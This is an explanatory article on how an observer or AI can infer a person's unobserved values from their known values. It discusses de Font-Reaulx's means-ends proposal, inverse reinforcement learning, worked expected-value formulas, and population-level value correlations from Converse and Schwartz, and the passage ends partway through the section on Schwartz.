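# Inferring a person's unobserved values from their other values

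## What it means for one value to be evidence for another

Value-to-value inference means reasoning from one thing a person cares about to another that nobody has yet seen them care about. People do this all the time. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx gives the example of a cousin of Emmanuel Macron. De Font-Reaulx does not know the cousin and has never seen him near a scorpion, but he is highly confident that the cousin does not want one in his bedroom tonight. He explains that the cousin presumably cares about his health and about keeping his body intact, and that a scorpion threatens both. This reasoning also matters for artificial intelligence, because an AI that acts on people's behalf observes only a small part of what they care about and has to estimate the rest.

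### Values, means and ends

A value here is a fact about someone's psychology. De Font-Reaulx writes it as an ordered pair ⟨o, v⟩, where o is an outcome and v is a number for how much the person cares about it, positive if they are for it and negative if they are against it. An outcome is a set of possible worlds. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", for example, stands for all the fully specified worlds in which the tower is in Rome, however else they differ. The number represents how the person would judge the outcome if they encountered it, so people have values about things they have never thought of, such as a scorpion in their bedroom. A person who wants to smoke values smoking in this sense, even if smoking is unwise.

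The pair doesn't specify what goes on in the person's head. Sotala argues in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that the lack of a satisfactory definition of human values hampers the design of AIs that would learn them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the related notion of desire as a bundle of tendencies to act, feel and think: if Nora desires tea, she will typically make some, and feel the urge to if she hasn't. Social psychologists tend to use "value" for something more abstract and lasting. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) collects ten definitions from that literature, most of which describe values as general guides to conduct. An abstract value like fairness still fits the pair, as a very unspecific outcome.

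What people say and what they do are both imperfect evidence of their values. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) warn in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* that questionnaires often yield incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match real behaviour, while actions leave the values behind them implicit. They propose using actions together with the justifications people give for them. They also note that priorities shift with context. Someone who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the order in a pandemic. On the pair definition, this need not be a change of mind, because freedom in a pandemic and freedom in ordinary times are different outcomes.

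People value some outcomes for their own sake (intrinsic values, or ends) and others for what they expect them to bring about (instrumental values, or means). De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's illustration of a man who says he exercises for his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but can give no further reason for hating pain. An outcome can also be valued in both ways, as many people want health for itself and so that they can work.

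### Learning values from behaviour

Value learning refers to methods by which an AI estimates what people value from what they do or say. The LessWrong wiki entry *Value Learning* traces the idea to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. Dewey proposed giving a machine a pool of possible utility functions, each of which scores how things might go, rather than a single fixed goal. The machine would assign each function a probability based on what it had observed, then choose the action with the highest average score, weighted by those probabilities.

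Inverse reinforcement learning is a widely used method of this kind. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns numbers to states of the world, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) do the reverse. They assume that the observed behaviour is optimal and look for the reward function it optimises. Many reward functions usually fit. A reward of zero everywhere, for instance, makes every behaviour optimal. Longer observation does not solve this problem, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. People also don't always act optimally. Most algorithms treat their deviations as noise, but AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification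 in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) cautions that this assumption will be wrong in most situations.

Bayesian theory of mind brings in beliefs. "Theory of mind" is the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute mental states to others, and Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, modelled it as planning in reverse: given what someone did, which goal would have made that a sensible plan? In that model the agent knew its surroundings fully. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, allowed it to be mistaken. A hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and round a building, finds a Lebanese truck parked on the far side, and turns back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he likes Mexican food best, though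 no Mexican truck appears anywhere, and that he expected to find one behind the building. The model reaches the same verdict by scoring each combination of beliefs and desires:

P(beliefs, desires | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

The last term is the prior, the observer's starting probabilities. The term before it comes from a planning model in which the agent usually takes the action with the highest expected utility. The model's predictions closely tracked human judgements in two experiments. Because the agents were animated triangles with no actual desires, the experiments could test whether the model agreed with human observers, but not whether the observers were right.

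*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) makes the bolder claim that, for social preferences, one can infer the values behind a choice from the choice itself, with calibrated uncertainty. Even if this is true, a choice is direct evidence only of how the person values the outcomes at stake in it.

### The value generalization problem

De Font-Reaulx calls the remaining difficulty the value generalization problem. Let V be everything a person values and S the part of V they are able to communicate. An AI can form a picture of the person that is exactly right about S and wrong about the rest of V. Ben, for example, may convey what he thinks of tuna, van Gogh and the latest tax rise, but not what he thinks of an enormous number of outcomes that never came up. Some could not have come up, such as the use of a technology that does not exist yet or a catastrophe without precedent.

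People seem to value things that have no obvious common denominator. De Font-Reaulx lists fast cars, burgers, freedom of speech, the survival of the tiger and a proof of Fermat's last theorem, though he goes on to argue that this appearance is misleading. If people instead valued things strictly in proportion to pleasure and pain, we could infer much about their other values from a small S. An AI can ask people about some outcomes, but there are far too many to ask about them all, and Liscio and colleagues' doubts about questionnaires apply most strongly to the hypothetical ones.

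How much the gap matters depends on what the AI can do. Software that picks the next song only needs to be right about a person's values in music, but an AI with instrumental capacities beyond those of humans could bring about almost any kind of outcome, including far-fetched ones, and would need to be right about those too. *Value generalisation 2 the missing hole in AIs abilities*, a post on LessWrong, similarly argues that an aligned AI will have to reach human-like decisions in situations no human has ever encountered. The post adds that values, unlike empirical models, have no ground truth to test against. That is too strong for values as defined here, because how Ben would judge an outcome on encountering it is a fact about Ben. For ordinary outcomes, an experimenter can find out his judgment, hide it from the predictor and check the prediction against it. The post's claim has more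 force for unprecedented catastrophes, since nobody can run that check in advance.

### Evidence

A is evidence about B if learning A changes the probability of B. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

P(B | A) = P(A | B) × P(B) / P(A)

Suppose half the patients at a clinic want a flu vaccine, and 90% of those who want it dread the flu, compared with 60% of those who don't. If Miriam, a patient, dreads the flu, the probability that she wants the vaccine rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6, so her dread is rather weak evidence that she wants it. Now suppose Miriam also trusts the vaccine. Among patients who trust it, half want it, and 90% of those who want it dread the flu, compared with only 30% of those who don't. Her dread now raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. How much one value reveals about another therefore depends on what else the observer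 knows, especially about the person's beliefs.

Evidence also runs both ways. If dread of the flu makes wanting the vaccine more likely, then wanting the vaccine makes dread of the flu more likely, so an observer can reason from ends to means or from means to ends. But a value that explains another is not necessarily strong evidence for it. The cousin's concern for his health may well explain why he doesn't want a scorpion. But nearly everybody cares about their health, so learning that he does barely raises the probability that he doesn't want one, which was already close to 1. An observer who knew only that people in general hate scorpions would give the same answer as de Font-Reaulx. The example shows that one can predict a value without having observed it, but it doesn't show whether the prediction depends on knowing the person's other values or only on knowing what people generally want.

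### Four ways to link two values

**One value is a means to the other.** Miriam wants the vaccine because she wants to avoid the flu. This link depends on her beliefs, and on de Font-Reaulx's account it is as strong as the difference she expects the vaccine to make. If she came to believe that the vaccine was useless, or that she was immune, the link would disappear even though her feelings about the flu hadn't changed.

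**One value is a specific case of the other.** Osman and d'Inverno arrange values in a graph that runs from the general to the specific. For example, fairness is above balanced give and take and an even division of work. These specific values are what fairness consists in for a particular community, not causes of it. Each value has a number for its importance, from −1 to 1, and they propose that a general value should have the average importance of its specific forms. An algorithm can then calculate a missing number. If fairness is at 0.6 and give and take is at 0.8, an even division of work must be at 0.4. However, the averaging is a design decision, and people's actual values may not fit it. If someone puts fairness at 0.9 and give and take at 0.5, the division of work would have to be at 1.3, which is off the scale.

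**Both values have a common cause in the person.** A cautious temperament may lead someone to want a large savings account and to want no motorcycle in the family. Neither value is a means to the other or an instance of it. The 2009 paper by Baker and colleagues sketches a structure like this, in which general preferences apply across situations and produce a new goal in each. Once an observer knows how cautious the person is, knowing that they want the savings account may not help predict how they feel about the motorcycle.

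**One value can be evidence for another merely because the two occur together in a population.** In a fishing town, people who want larger fishing quotas probably also want the local football club to win, because of where they live. An observer with a record of many people's values can use such a correlation without knowing why it exists. It can predict well as long as the person resembles the people in the record. A fisherman who moved to the town last month may not care about the club.

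Confusing the links leads to wrong predictions, and this can also happen within one person's record. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, imagine a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that infers a preference for family medicine will recommend the wrong doctors. The researchers showed nine language models a user's choices in which a moral value always came paired with a superficial feature. For example, the user might choose a formally worded option that avoided harm over an informally worded one that promoted justice. People who rated the items could reliably tell the moral values from the superficial features. The researchers then swapped the pairings and had each model predict the user's next choice. On average the models followed the moral value only 30% of the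 time, where chance would give 50%, favouring the superficial feature instead. They stayed below chance even when told to go by the deeper value. The user's earlier choices fitted both readings equally well, so by Bayes' rule only the prior could decide between them.

### Bayesian networks and generative models

A Bayesian network represents such links as a graph. Each variable is a node, with arrows running into it from the variables it directly depends on and a table of its probabilities given those variables. Multiplying the matching entries from each table gives the probability of any complete combination of states. For Miriam, an observer could draw arrows to "wants the vaccine" from "dreads the flu" and "believes the vaccine works". Learning the state of one node can then change the probabilities at others. For example, learning that Miriam dreads the flu changes the probability that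 she wants the vaccine. That information alone doesn't change the probability that she believes the vaccine works, because this network has no arrow between the dread and the belief and gives them no common cause.

De Font-Reaulx also uses such a network to represent the person's own world model, meaning her beliefs about what leads to what. In that network, the arrow runs from being vaccinated to being free of flu, because Miriam believes the first causes the second. In the observer's network, the influence runs the opposite way, from caring about the flu to caring about the vaccine. Some reasoning about other minds does not fit into a single network. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) gives the example of Zoe, who picks a bar in the hope of meeting Ali. Her choice depends on her inference about where Ali works. Because this inference is nested inside a decision,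 the paper represents the case with a small programming language instead.

Writers on this subject call models "generative" in two senses. In the first, a generative model describes the process that produces the data. For example, *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) describes a model of how goals lead to actions, which an observer inverts to infer goals from actions. A bare association, such as "she reaches for it, so she wants it", doesn't describe such a process. In the second sense, a system is generative if it gives answers for an unlimited range of new cases, much as a grammar covers sentences nobody has yet spoken. A model can be generative in one sense but not the other. A good model of how someone acquired their taste in ten foods may not predict their taste in an eleventh, and a program can return a number for any outcome without modelling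 how the person arrives at their values. De Font-Reaulx's proposal needs both senses, because the process that produces values should be simple enough to model and general enough to cover outcomes no one has encountered.

On one view, an AI can derive a person's unseen values from their goals and beliefs about what causes what. A rival approach is to predict those values from patterns across many people, whether or not anyone can explain the patterns. Sceptics hold that a few known values determine very little about the rest.

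## The case for deriving values from a person's ends and beliefs

De Font-Reaulx argues for deriving unseen values from a person's ends and beliefs in a short philosophical paper with no experiments, written for a 2023 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. His CV lists the paper as non-archival, meaning it does not count as a formal publication. A related essay won him $5,000 in a contest that year, and *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* includes his summary of the essay and a judge's comments.

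### From explaining actions to explaining values

People often predict what a stranger wants, and de Font-Reaulx thinks they do it by asking how an outcome would affect things the stranger surely cares about. His scorpion example can't confirm this, because people could make the same prediction from what others generally think of scorpions.

A variation separates the two methods better. Suppose Macron's cousin is a wildlife photographer who uses his bedroom as a studio. A magazine has offered him a large fee for pictures of a harmless species of scorpion, and the deadline is tomorrow morning. Most people would now predict that he wants a scorpion in his bedroom tonight, even if they had never heard of another scorpion photographer. The general dislike of scorpions gives them no reason to change their prediction, but they can derive the new one from his ends and beliefs, since he now expects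 the scorpion to earn him money and no longer expects it to hurt him. This is still only an intuition about what people would predict, and it doesn't show how often such predictions are right. In his contest summary, de Font-Reaulx gives people's accuracy in predicting each other's values as an example of an assumption that "could relatively easily be false".

De Font-Reaulx next extends Bayesian theory of mind beyond actions, observing that a person's goals can explain their other values in the same way they explain actions. Miriam goes to the clinic because she wants the flu vaccine, and she wants the vaccine because she wants to avoid the flu. So an observer who knows that Miriam wants to avoid the flu, and that she believes the vaccine helps, can infer that she wants the vaccine and will probably get it. De Font-Reaulx also reasons in the other direction, from her wanting the vaccine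 to her wanting to avoid the flu, although people can want the same thing for different ends.

If you keep asking someone why they value something, the answers eventually run out, as they did for Hume's man who hated pain. De Font-Reaulx concludes that values form a hierarchy. People value most outcomes because they expect those outcomes to promote others, and so on down to their ends. He therefore rejects the common view that human values are irreducibly complex. Wants that seem to have nothing in common may come from the same few ends in different circumstances. How much this simplifies the task depends on how many ends a person has, and he doesn't estimate the number. If someone wants the tiger to survive for no further reason, nobody can derive that value from their other ends.

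De Font-Reaulx also says that cognitive neuroscience gives overwhelming support to this structure. He cites research that explains motivation, and many other mental functions, by calculations of expected value in a common currency. But a creature can value things on a common scale without keeping any record of what they are for. Q-learning is a standard example from reinforcement learning, described in Rawat and Rust's (2026) survey of methods for inferring preferences from behaviour, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A Q-learning program stores a number for each action in each situation. After acting, it moves the number for that action towards the reward it has just received plus the highest number stored for the situation it is now in. It needs no model of which actions lead to which situations. If people store some of their values this way, those values will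 lag behind their beliefs. Someone who has stopped believing that breakfast is good for them may go on wanting it, whereas on de Font-Reaulx's account the instrumental part of the want should disappear with the belief.

### The formula

In an appendix, de Font-Reaulx proposes a way to calculate the value of any outcome o from a person's world model. Let r(o) be the intrinsic value of o for that person, let P stand for the person's own probabilities, and let x₁ to xₙ be the outcomes on which o has a causal bearing. Then

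V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Each Impact term compares what the person expects with o to what they expect without it:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) P(x | o) + V(not-x) P(not-x | o)] − [V(x) P(x | not-o) + V(not-x) P(not-x | not-o)]

Since P(not-x | o) is just 1 − P(x | o), and likewise for not-o, the terms collect into a simple product:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not-x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not-o)]

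The first bracket is the stake, or how much it matters to the person whether x happens. The second is how much o raises or lowers the chance of x.

De Font-Reaulx applies this to Miriam without putting numbers on it. For illustration, let having the flu be worth −100 to her and not having it 0, and suppose she puts her risk of flu this winter at 12% without the vaccine and 4% with it. If she doesn't care about vaccination for its own sake, then

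V(vaccinated) = (−100 − 0) × (0.04 − 0.12) = +8

This predicts, for example, that she will accept a wait at the clinic that bothers her at −5 but not one that bothers her at −10. If she also minds the injection itself, at −3, then r(o) is −3 and the total falls to +5.

Miriam's beliefs matter as much as her dislike of the flu. If she knew she was immune, or thought the vaccine did nothing, the second bracket would be 0 and so would the value of the vaccine. If she believed that the vaccine gives people the flu and would raise her risk to 15%, its value would be −100 × 0.03 = −3, and she would want to avoid it even though she disliked the flu just as much.

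### Learning that something happened and making it happen

De Font-Reaulx says the conditional probabilities in the formula are a simplification. P(x | o) is how likely Miriam would think x is if she learned that o had happened. But the value of o as a means depends on how likely she thinks x would be if someone made o happen, and the two probabilities can differ greatly.

Suppose half the people in Miriam's town are frail and half are robust, and she doesn't know which group she belongs to. She believes the vaccine cuts a frail person's risk of flu from 20% to 6%, and a robust person's from 4% to 2%. She also believes 90% of frail people get the vaccine but only 10% of robust people do. The risk of flu is then 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 2% = 5.6% among vaccinated people, and 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 4% = 5.6% among unvaccinated people. If the formula uses conditional probabilities, it gives the vaccine no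 value to Miriam, even though she believes it would help her whichever group she is in.

De Font-Reaulx's remedy is the do operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causation. P(x | do(o)) is the probability of x if something from outside makes o happen without changing the causes of o. De Font-Reaulx applies it to hypothetical changes inside the person's own world model. Giving Miriam the vaccine doesn't make her more likely to be frail, so that probability stays at one half. Her risk is then the average of 6% and 2% with the vaccine, which is 4%, and the average of 20% and 4% without it, which is 12%. These figures match the earlier calculation, so the vaccine is again worth +8. As a further safeguard, he would use the probability that x would happen if o did, but in Pearl's models this equals P(x | do(o)).

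### The Bellman equation

The formula resembles one at the heart of reinforcement learning, as de Font-Reaulx points out. The Bellman equation defines how good it is for an agent to be in a state s. In the version that Rawat and Rust give,

V(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + β Σ V(s′) p(s′ | s, a)]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum runs over all possible next states s′. So the value of a state is the immediate reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that action may lead to.

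The main difference is that the Bellman equation gives a total, whereas de Font-Reaulx subtracts whatever would have happened anyway. He gives the example of someone already immune to the flu. If the vaccine always worked, nobody who had it would catch the flu, so they would all be in an equally good state whether or not they had been immune before. But only those who weren't immune had a reason to want the vaccine.

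One kind of value is easy to derive from the other. If we ignore discounting, Miriam's future is worth −4 with the vaccine and −12 without it, and the difference is the +8 from before. Reinforcement learning uses a closely related comparison called the advantage of an action, which is the action's long-run value minus the value of the state in which the agent takes it.

### Chains of means

Miriam's example has only one link between means and end. De Font-Reaulx intends the formula for hierarchies with many layers, but he doesn't work through one. The following check, including the proposed repair, is not from his paper.

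Suppose a student, Amara, wants a scholarship because it would help her go to university, and wants to go to university because it would help her become a doctor. Only becoming a doctor matters to her in itself, and she values it at 1 and not becoming one at 0. She thinks the scholarship would raise her chance of going to university from 0.1 to 0.9, and that university would raise her chance of becoming a doctor from 0 to 0.5. Her chance of becoming a doctor is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 with the scholarship and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 without it, so the scholarship should be worth 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.4 to her.

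De Font-Reaulx's formula correctly values university at 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Valuing the scholarship also requires V(no university), which the paper doesn't specify how to calculate. Not going to university is an outcome like any other, so the natural choice is to apply the same formula. Not going lowers her chance of becoming a doctor by 0.5, so it is worth −0.5. The stake is then 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, which makes the scholarship worth 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, twice the correct value.

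V(university) already measures how much better it is to go to university than not to go, so subtracting V(no university) mistakenly counts that difference twice. Each further link doubles the value again. If winning an essay prize would raise Amara's chance of the scholarship by 0.5, the prize should be worth 0.2 to her, but the formula gives [0.8 − (−0.8)] × 0.5 = 0.8, which is four times too high. An AI that used these numbers would conclude that Amara cares more about the essay prize than about going to university. In a chain of ten links, the value of the means furthest from the end would be 512 times too high.

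One could avoid the doubling by giving "no university" only its intrinsic value, which is 0 here. This gives the right value for the chain, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. But the formula adds up the scholarship's impact on everything it causally affects, including both going to university and becoming a doctor. Each contributes 0.4, so the total is 0.8, which counts the same benefit twice. Counting only immediate effects fixes this for Amara's chain, but not for every case. Suppose scholarship holders also get a hospital placement that adds 0.1 to their chance of becoming a doctor, whether or not they go to university. The scholarship now raises Amara's chance by a total of 0.5. Becoming a doctor is now also an immediate effect, so the formula adds 0.4 for university to 0.5 for becoming a doctor, and gives 0.9.

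The repair is to count each intrinsic value once and multiply it by the total causal effect of o on it, through whatever routes:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ [r(x) − r(not-x)] × [P(x | do(o)) − P(x | do(not-o))]

Here r(o) is how much the person prefers o to not-o for its own sake. University drops out of the sum because it has no intrinsic value for Amara, and the scholarship is worth 0.4, or 0.5 with the placement. Miriam's vaccine is still worth +8. The Bellman equation gives the same answers if one works out the total value of each possible future before subtracting.

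Values in the middle of a chain can still be evidence. If the scholarship matters to Amara only because it helps her go to university, its value is V(university) times the difference it makes to her chance of going, or 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. An observer who knew how much she wanted to go to university could predict this without knowing why. The prediction would fail if the scholarship also mattered to her for other reasons, such as prestige.

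Both the original formula and the repaired one assume that a person's intrinsic values add up. Shoham (2013), in *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks*, gives an example in which they don't. Someone's life is worth 5 to them if they are healthy and wealthy, 2 if they are only healthy, 1 if they are only wealthy and 0 if they are neither. A gamble that makes all four combinations equally likely has an average value of 2. A second gamble, with an even chance of being both healthy and wealthy or neither, has an average value of 2.5. Both gambles give a one-half chance of health and a one-half chance of wealth, so a formula that adds separate values for health and wealth can't explain why this person prefers the second. To cover such cases, one has to value each possible course of events as a whole, then subtract the average value expected without o from the average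 expected with it.

None of this counts against the idea that people value means for their expected effects, but the paper's formula, as written, doesn't work for the many-layered hierarchies de Font-Reaulx has in mind. John Wentworth, the judge in the 2023 contest, called the idea behind the essay interesting and new to him, but complained that the essay had little technical development.

### What a utility function leaves out

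These links are familiar from everyday life, but value learning has neglected them. De Font-Reaulx blames the way researchers represent values. A utility function might show that Miriam values vaccination at +8 and the flu at −100, but not that she values vaccination because of the flu. Someone who disliked the flu just as much but got the vaccine only to please their mother could have the same two numbers. If the vaccine turned out to be useless, Miriam would stop wanting it, but the other person might still want it.

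Wentworth's comments restate the proposal in more standard technical terms. He thinks a structure like a Bayesian network, but for ends and means, could be more useful than a "flat" list of preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a related but broader objection, that preferences fail to capture the "thick semantic content" of human values. De Font-Reaulx is content to represent values as numbers, as long as the reasons for those values are represented too.

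The charge is fair against a bare list of utilities, but decision theorists usually combine utilities with probabilities. De Font-Reaulx himself notes that Miriam's case fits the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. In that theory, the value of an outcome is the average value of all the possible worlds in which it happens, weighted by how likely the person thinks each world is, given that outcome. Jeffrey's theory uses conditional probabilities, so it would need the same correction with the do operator. Given Miriam's utilities for whole worlds and her probabilities, one can calculate how much she values vaccination and see that the flu is the reason, which is lost only if one keeps the resulting number without the calculation.

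Others had already tried to give utilities a graph structure when de Font-Reaulx wrote, so the flat list was not the only representation available. A reader's comment on the contest announcement points to Shoham, who set out to do for utilities what Bayesian networks do for probabilities. He divides a person's satisfaction into factors whose shares add up to 1. For example, someone who cares only about cars might get 0.7 of their satisfaction from a Ford, 0.2 from a Maserati and 0.1 from a Rolls-Royce. If an observer then learns that this person takes no pleasure in British cars, the Ford's share rises to 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78. This is a kind of inference from one value to another, but it concerns only relative shares, and it can't represent that someone wants the Ford in order to get to work. *Expected Utility Networks* (2013) combines probabilities and utilities in a single graph, which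 can also be used to calculate expected utilities.

### Reward and value in inverse reinforcement learning

De Font-Reaulx's more specific complaint about inverse reinforcement learning is that researchers treat the reward function as a utility function, and so infer people's preferences instead of the rewards that helped produce them. In his picture of human motivation, reward is a basic evaluation of experiences as good or bad, and value is the total that a person arrives at by also predicting what an outcome will lead to. If Miriam gets the vaccine, an algorithm might infer that she finds vaccination rewarding. That would misdescribe her psychology and prevent the algorithm from inferring that she wants to avoid the flu.

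This is mistaken about what inverse reinforcement learning can represent. The method uses the same ingredients as the Bellman equation, in which r stands for reward, p for what leads to what, and V for long-run value. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell look for rewards that make the observed behaviour optimal in the long run, not for rewards attached to whatever the person chooses. If p includes the vaccine's effect on flu risk, an algorithm can explain Miriam's choice with a reward of −100 for the flu and none for vaccination. Similarly, the food-truck model of Baker and colleagues explains the student's walk round the building by what he hopes to find there, without assuming that he enjoys the walk.

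Inverse reinforcement learning can infer one value from another. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir combine prior knowledge about rewards with evidence from someone's actions to get a probability for each possible reward function. If Miriam has said that she dreads the flu, the prior knowledge can include that. The model can then calculate the long-run value of vaccination before anyone has seen her visit a clinic. De Font-Reaulx concedes that model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent has a model of what its actions lead to, has the basic tools for representing such links. He adds that he knows of no Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning that builds in a hierarchy of values.

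His worry about Miriam is better founded as a point about what algorithms can learn from behaviour. A method that can represent the right explanation may have no reason to choose it. Rawat and Rust describe a whole family of reward functions that lead to exactly the same behaviour. Start with any reward function r, choose any function h that gives each state a number, and define

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

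This is called potential shaping. It adds a number when the agent is about to enter a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves, which doesn't change which course of action is best. Suppose Miriam's true rewards are −100 for having the flu and 0 for everything else. Ignoring discounting, suppose the number h for each state is −100 for having the flu, 0 for getting through the winter without it, −4 for having had the vaccine, −12 for having gone without, and −12 for the moment before she decides. The new reward function gives +8 for getting the vaccine and 0 for everything else, including the flu. It predicts the same choice as the true reward function, so watching Miriam get vaccinated every winter would never show which is correct. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this ambiguity also exists in a more general class of environments.

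The two reward functions predict different behaviour when the facts change. If the vaccine stops working and Miriam knows it, the true rewards imply that she will stop getting it, while the shaped rewards imply that she will continue. Rawat and Rust warn that an estimate can fit past behaviour perfectly and still predict the wrong behaviour in a new environment. Their simplest example sets the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This always fits past behaviour because it counts the long-run value of each action as part of its immediate reward. De Font-Reaulx objects to this same confusion.

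*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines one way developers could make this mistake when they train an AI on people's judgements. People compare pairs of short stretches of behaviour, and an algorithm looks for rewards that explain their preferences. Developers usually assume that people prefer the stretch that collects more reward. If people instead prefer the stretch with better decisions, the algorithm learns the advantage of each action, and the developers then use it as though it were the reward. In Miriam's case, the learned function would give 0 for getting the vaccine, −8 for skipping it and 0 for having the flu. How often this happens depends on how people make such comparisons.

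An observer can settle the matter by watching the same person under different conditions. In a year when everyone knows that the vaccine doesn't match the virus, Miriam will skip the shot if her concern is the flu. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to resolve the ambiguity. Their own method for choosing where to observe an expert first tries each available environment in turn, then picks whichever should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn rewards that worked equally well across environments.

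Economists use a similar approach to predict the effects of policies that a country has never tried. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Gillingham and colleagues of the Danish car market, where taxes on new cars have long been among the highest in the world. Past taxes varied too little to show directly how people would respond to lower ones, so the researchers estimated what car owners cared about under the existing tax, then simulated how they would behave under others. Their model implements de Font-Reaulx's step from ends to means, but a simulation can't show how accurate its predictions are.

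Such methods still assume away some of the hardest parts of the problem. Villin and colleagues assume that the learner starts with a list of features that might matter to the expert and only has to learn how much each one matters. If the flu is not on the list, no amount of observation will reveal that Miriam cares about it. Such a list may be easy to write for a robot that moves objects around a table, but de Font-Reaulx wants to predict values across a person's whole life.

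Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen match the actual probabilities. An algorithm that makes this assumption uses the true effect of the vaccine instead of the effect Miriam expects. If she refuses the vaccine because she thinks it causes the flu, the algorithm will infer that she dislikes vaccination or doesn't mind being ill. De Font-Reaulx's formula avoids this error by using her own probabilities, but it doesn't include a method for finding them.

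## The case for predicting values from patterns across people

The alternative to derivation is a population model, a statistical model of how values correlate across many people, whatever the reason. An observer can use it to estimate a person's unknown values from their known ones. The strength of these correlations, which social scientists have studied for decades, determines how accurate the estimates can be.

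### Constraint in political beliefs

In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse used "constraint" to mean how closely a person's attitudes are linked. In the static sense, constraint is how well an observer who knows one of a person's attitudes could predict the others. In Converse's example, an American who opposes expanding Social Security probably also opposes nationalising industries and a steeply progressive income tax. In the dynamic sense, constraint is the probability that a change in one attitude will lead the person to change others.

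Converse thought that logic explains little of this. Nobody can consistently want higher government spending, lower taxes and a healthier budget all at once, yet the Americans who favoured more welfare services tended to be the ones most insistent on cutting taxes. He thought constraint comes mostly from society. People in the same social position share interests and information, and a very small number of people combine ideas into packages. Others adopt these whole and learn which ideas go together, often without learning why. Converse expected most Americans to know that communists were atheists, but he would have been surprised if more than a quarter had even tried to explain the connection.

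The statistical approach has an advantage over derivation when people pick up values in packages. Two values can belong to the same package without either being a means to the other, so an observer who reasons from ends and beliefs may miss the link, but a record of many people's values will show it. Packages change, though, so a record from one period can mislead an observer in another. Converse points out that the American temperance movement, which by the 1960s looked like a natural ally of the small-town Republican right, had important allies on the urban left some eighty years earlier.

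To measure constraint, Converse compared candidates for Congress in 1958 with a sample of the electorate from the same year. Both groups answered similar questions about issues such as job guarantees, federal aid to education and foreign aid. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means the strongest possible, the average association between two domestic issues was 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the public. The averages were 0.25 and 0.11 between a domestic issue and a foreign one, and 0.39 and 0.11 between an issue and party preference. Some associations had opposite directions in the two groups. For example, candidates who favoured federal aid to education tended to favour American involvement abroad, but among the public the association was slightly negative. Using the candidates' pattern to predict voters' views on this pair would have been less accurate than assuming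 no connection.

Converse also had answers from the same voters at several points over four years. On a typical issue, only about 13 in 20 took the same side two years later, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. He proposed that some people hold firm opinions while the rest answer more or less at random. If so, only 6 in 20 have firm opinions, and half of the other 14 repeat their earlier answer by chance. This explanation almost perfectly fitted the answers on the role of government and private enterprise in areas like housing and electricity, and fitted those on other issues somewhat less well. Converse estimated from voting records that members of Congress were far more consistent, and that 18 in 20 would take the same side again.

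Badly worded questions could also produce unstable answers. To check this, Converse looked at people who had raised a topic unprompted, and found that they gave much more stable answers to the same questions about it. When people had firm opinions on two issues, those opinions also tended to be much more strongly correlated than in the public as a whole. The low averages therefore seem to combine people whose answers are a good guide to their other values with people whose answers are almost no help in predicting them. An observer can begin to tell these people apart by asking the same question twice.

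If a value is how someone would judge an outcome they encountered, a person who answers a question at random may still have a value to predict. For example, a voter with no opinion on who should run the power stations may care a great deal about power cuts.

### Schwartz's circle

The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz looked for a pattern among much more general values, which people treat as guiding principles in life. He distinguished ten and arranged them in a circle in this order: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Universalism is concern for the welfare of all people and for nature, and benevolence is concern for the people one is close to.

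Most of the ten values fall into four broader groups. Self-enhancement (power and achievement) lies opposite self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Openness to change (stimulation and self-direction) lies opposite conservation (tradition, conformity and security). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement.

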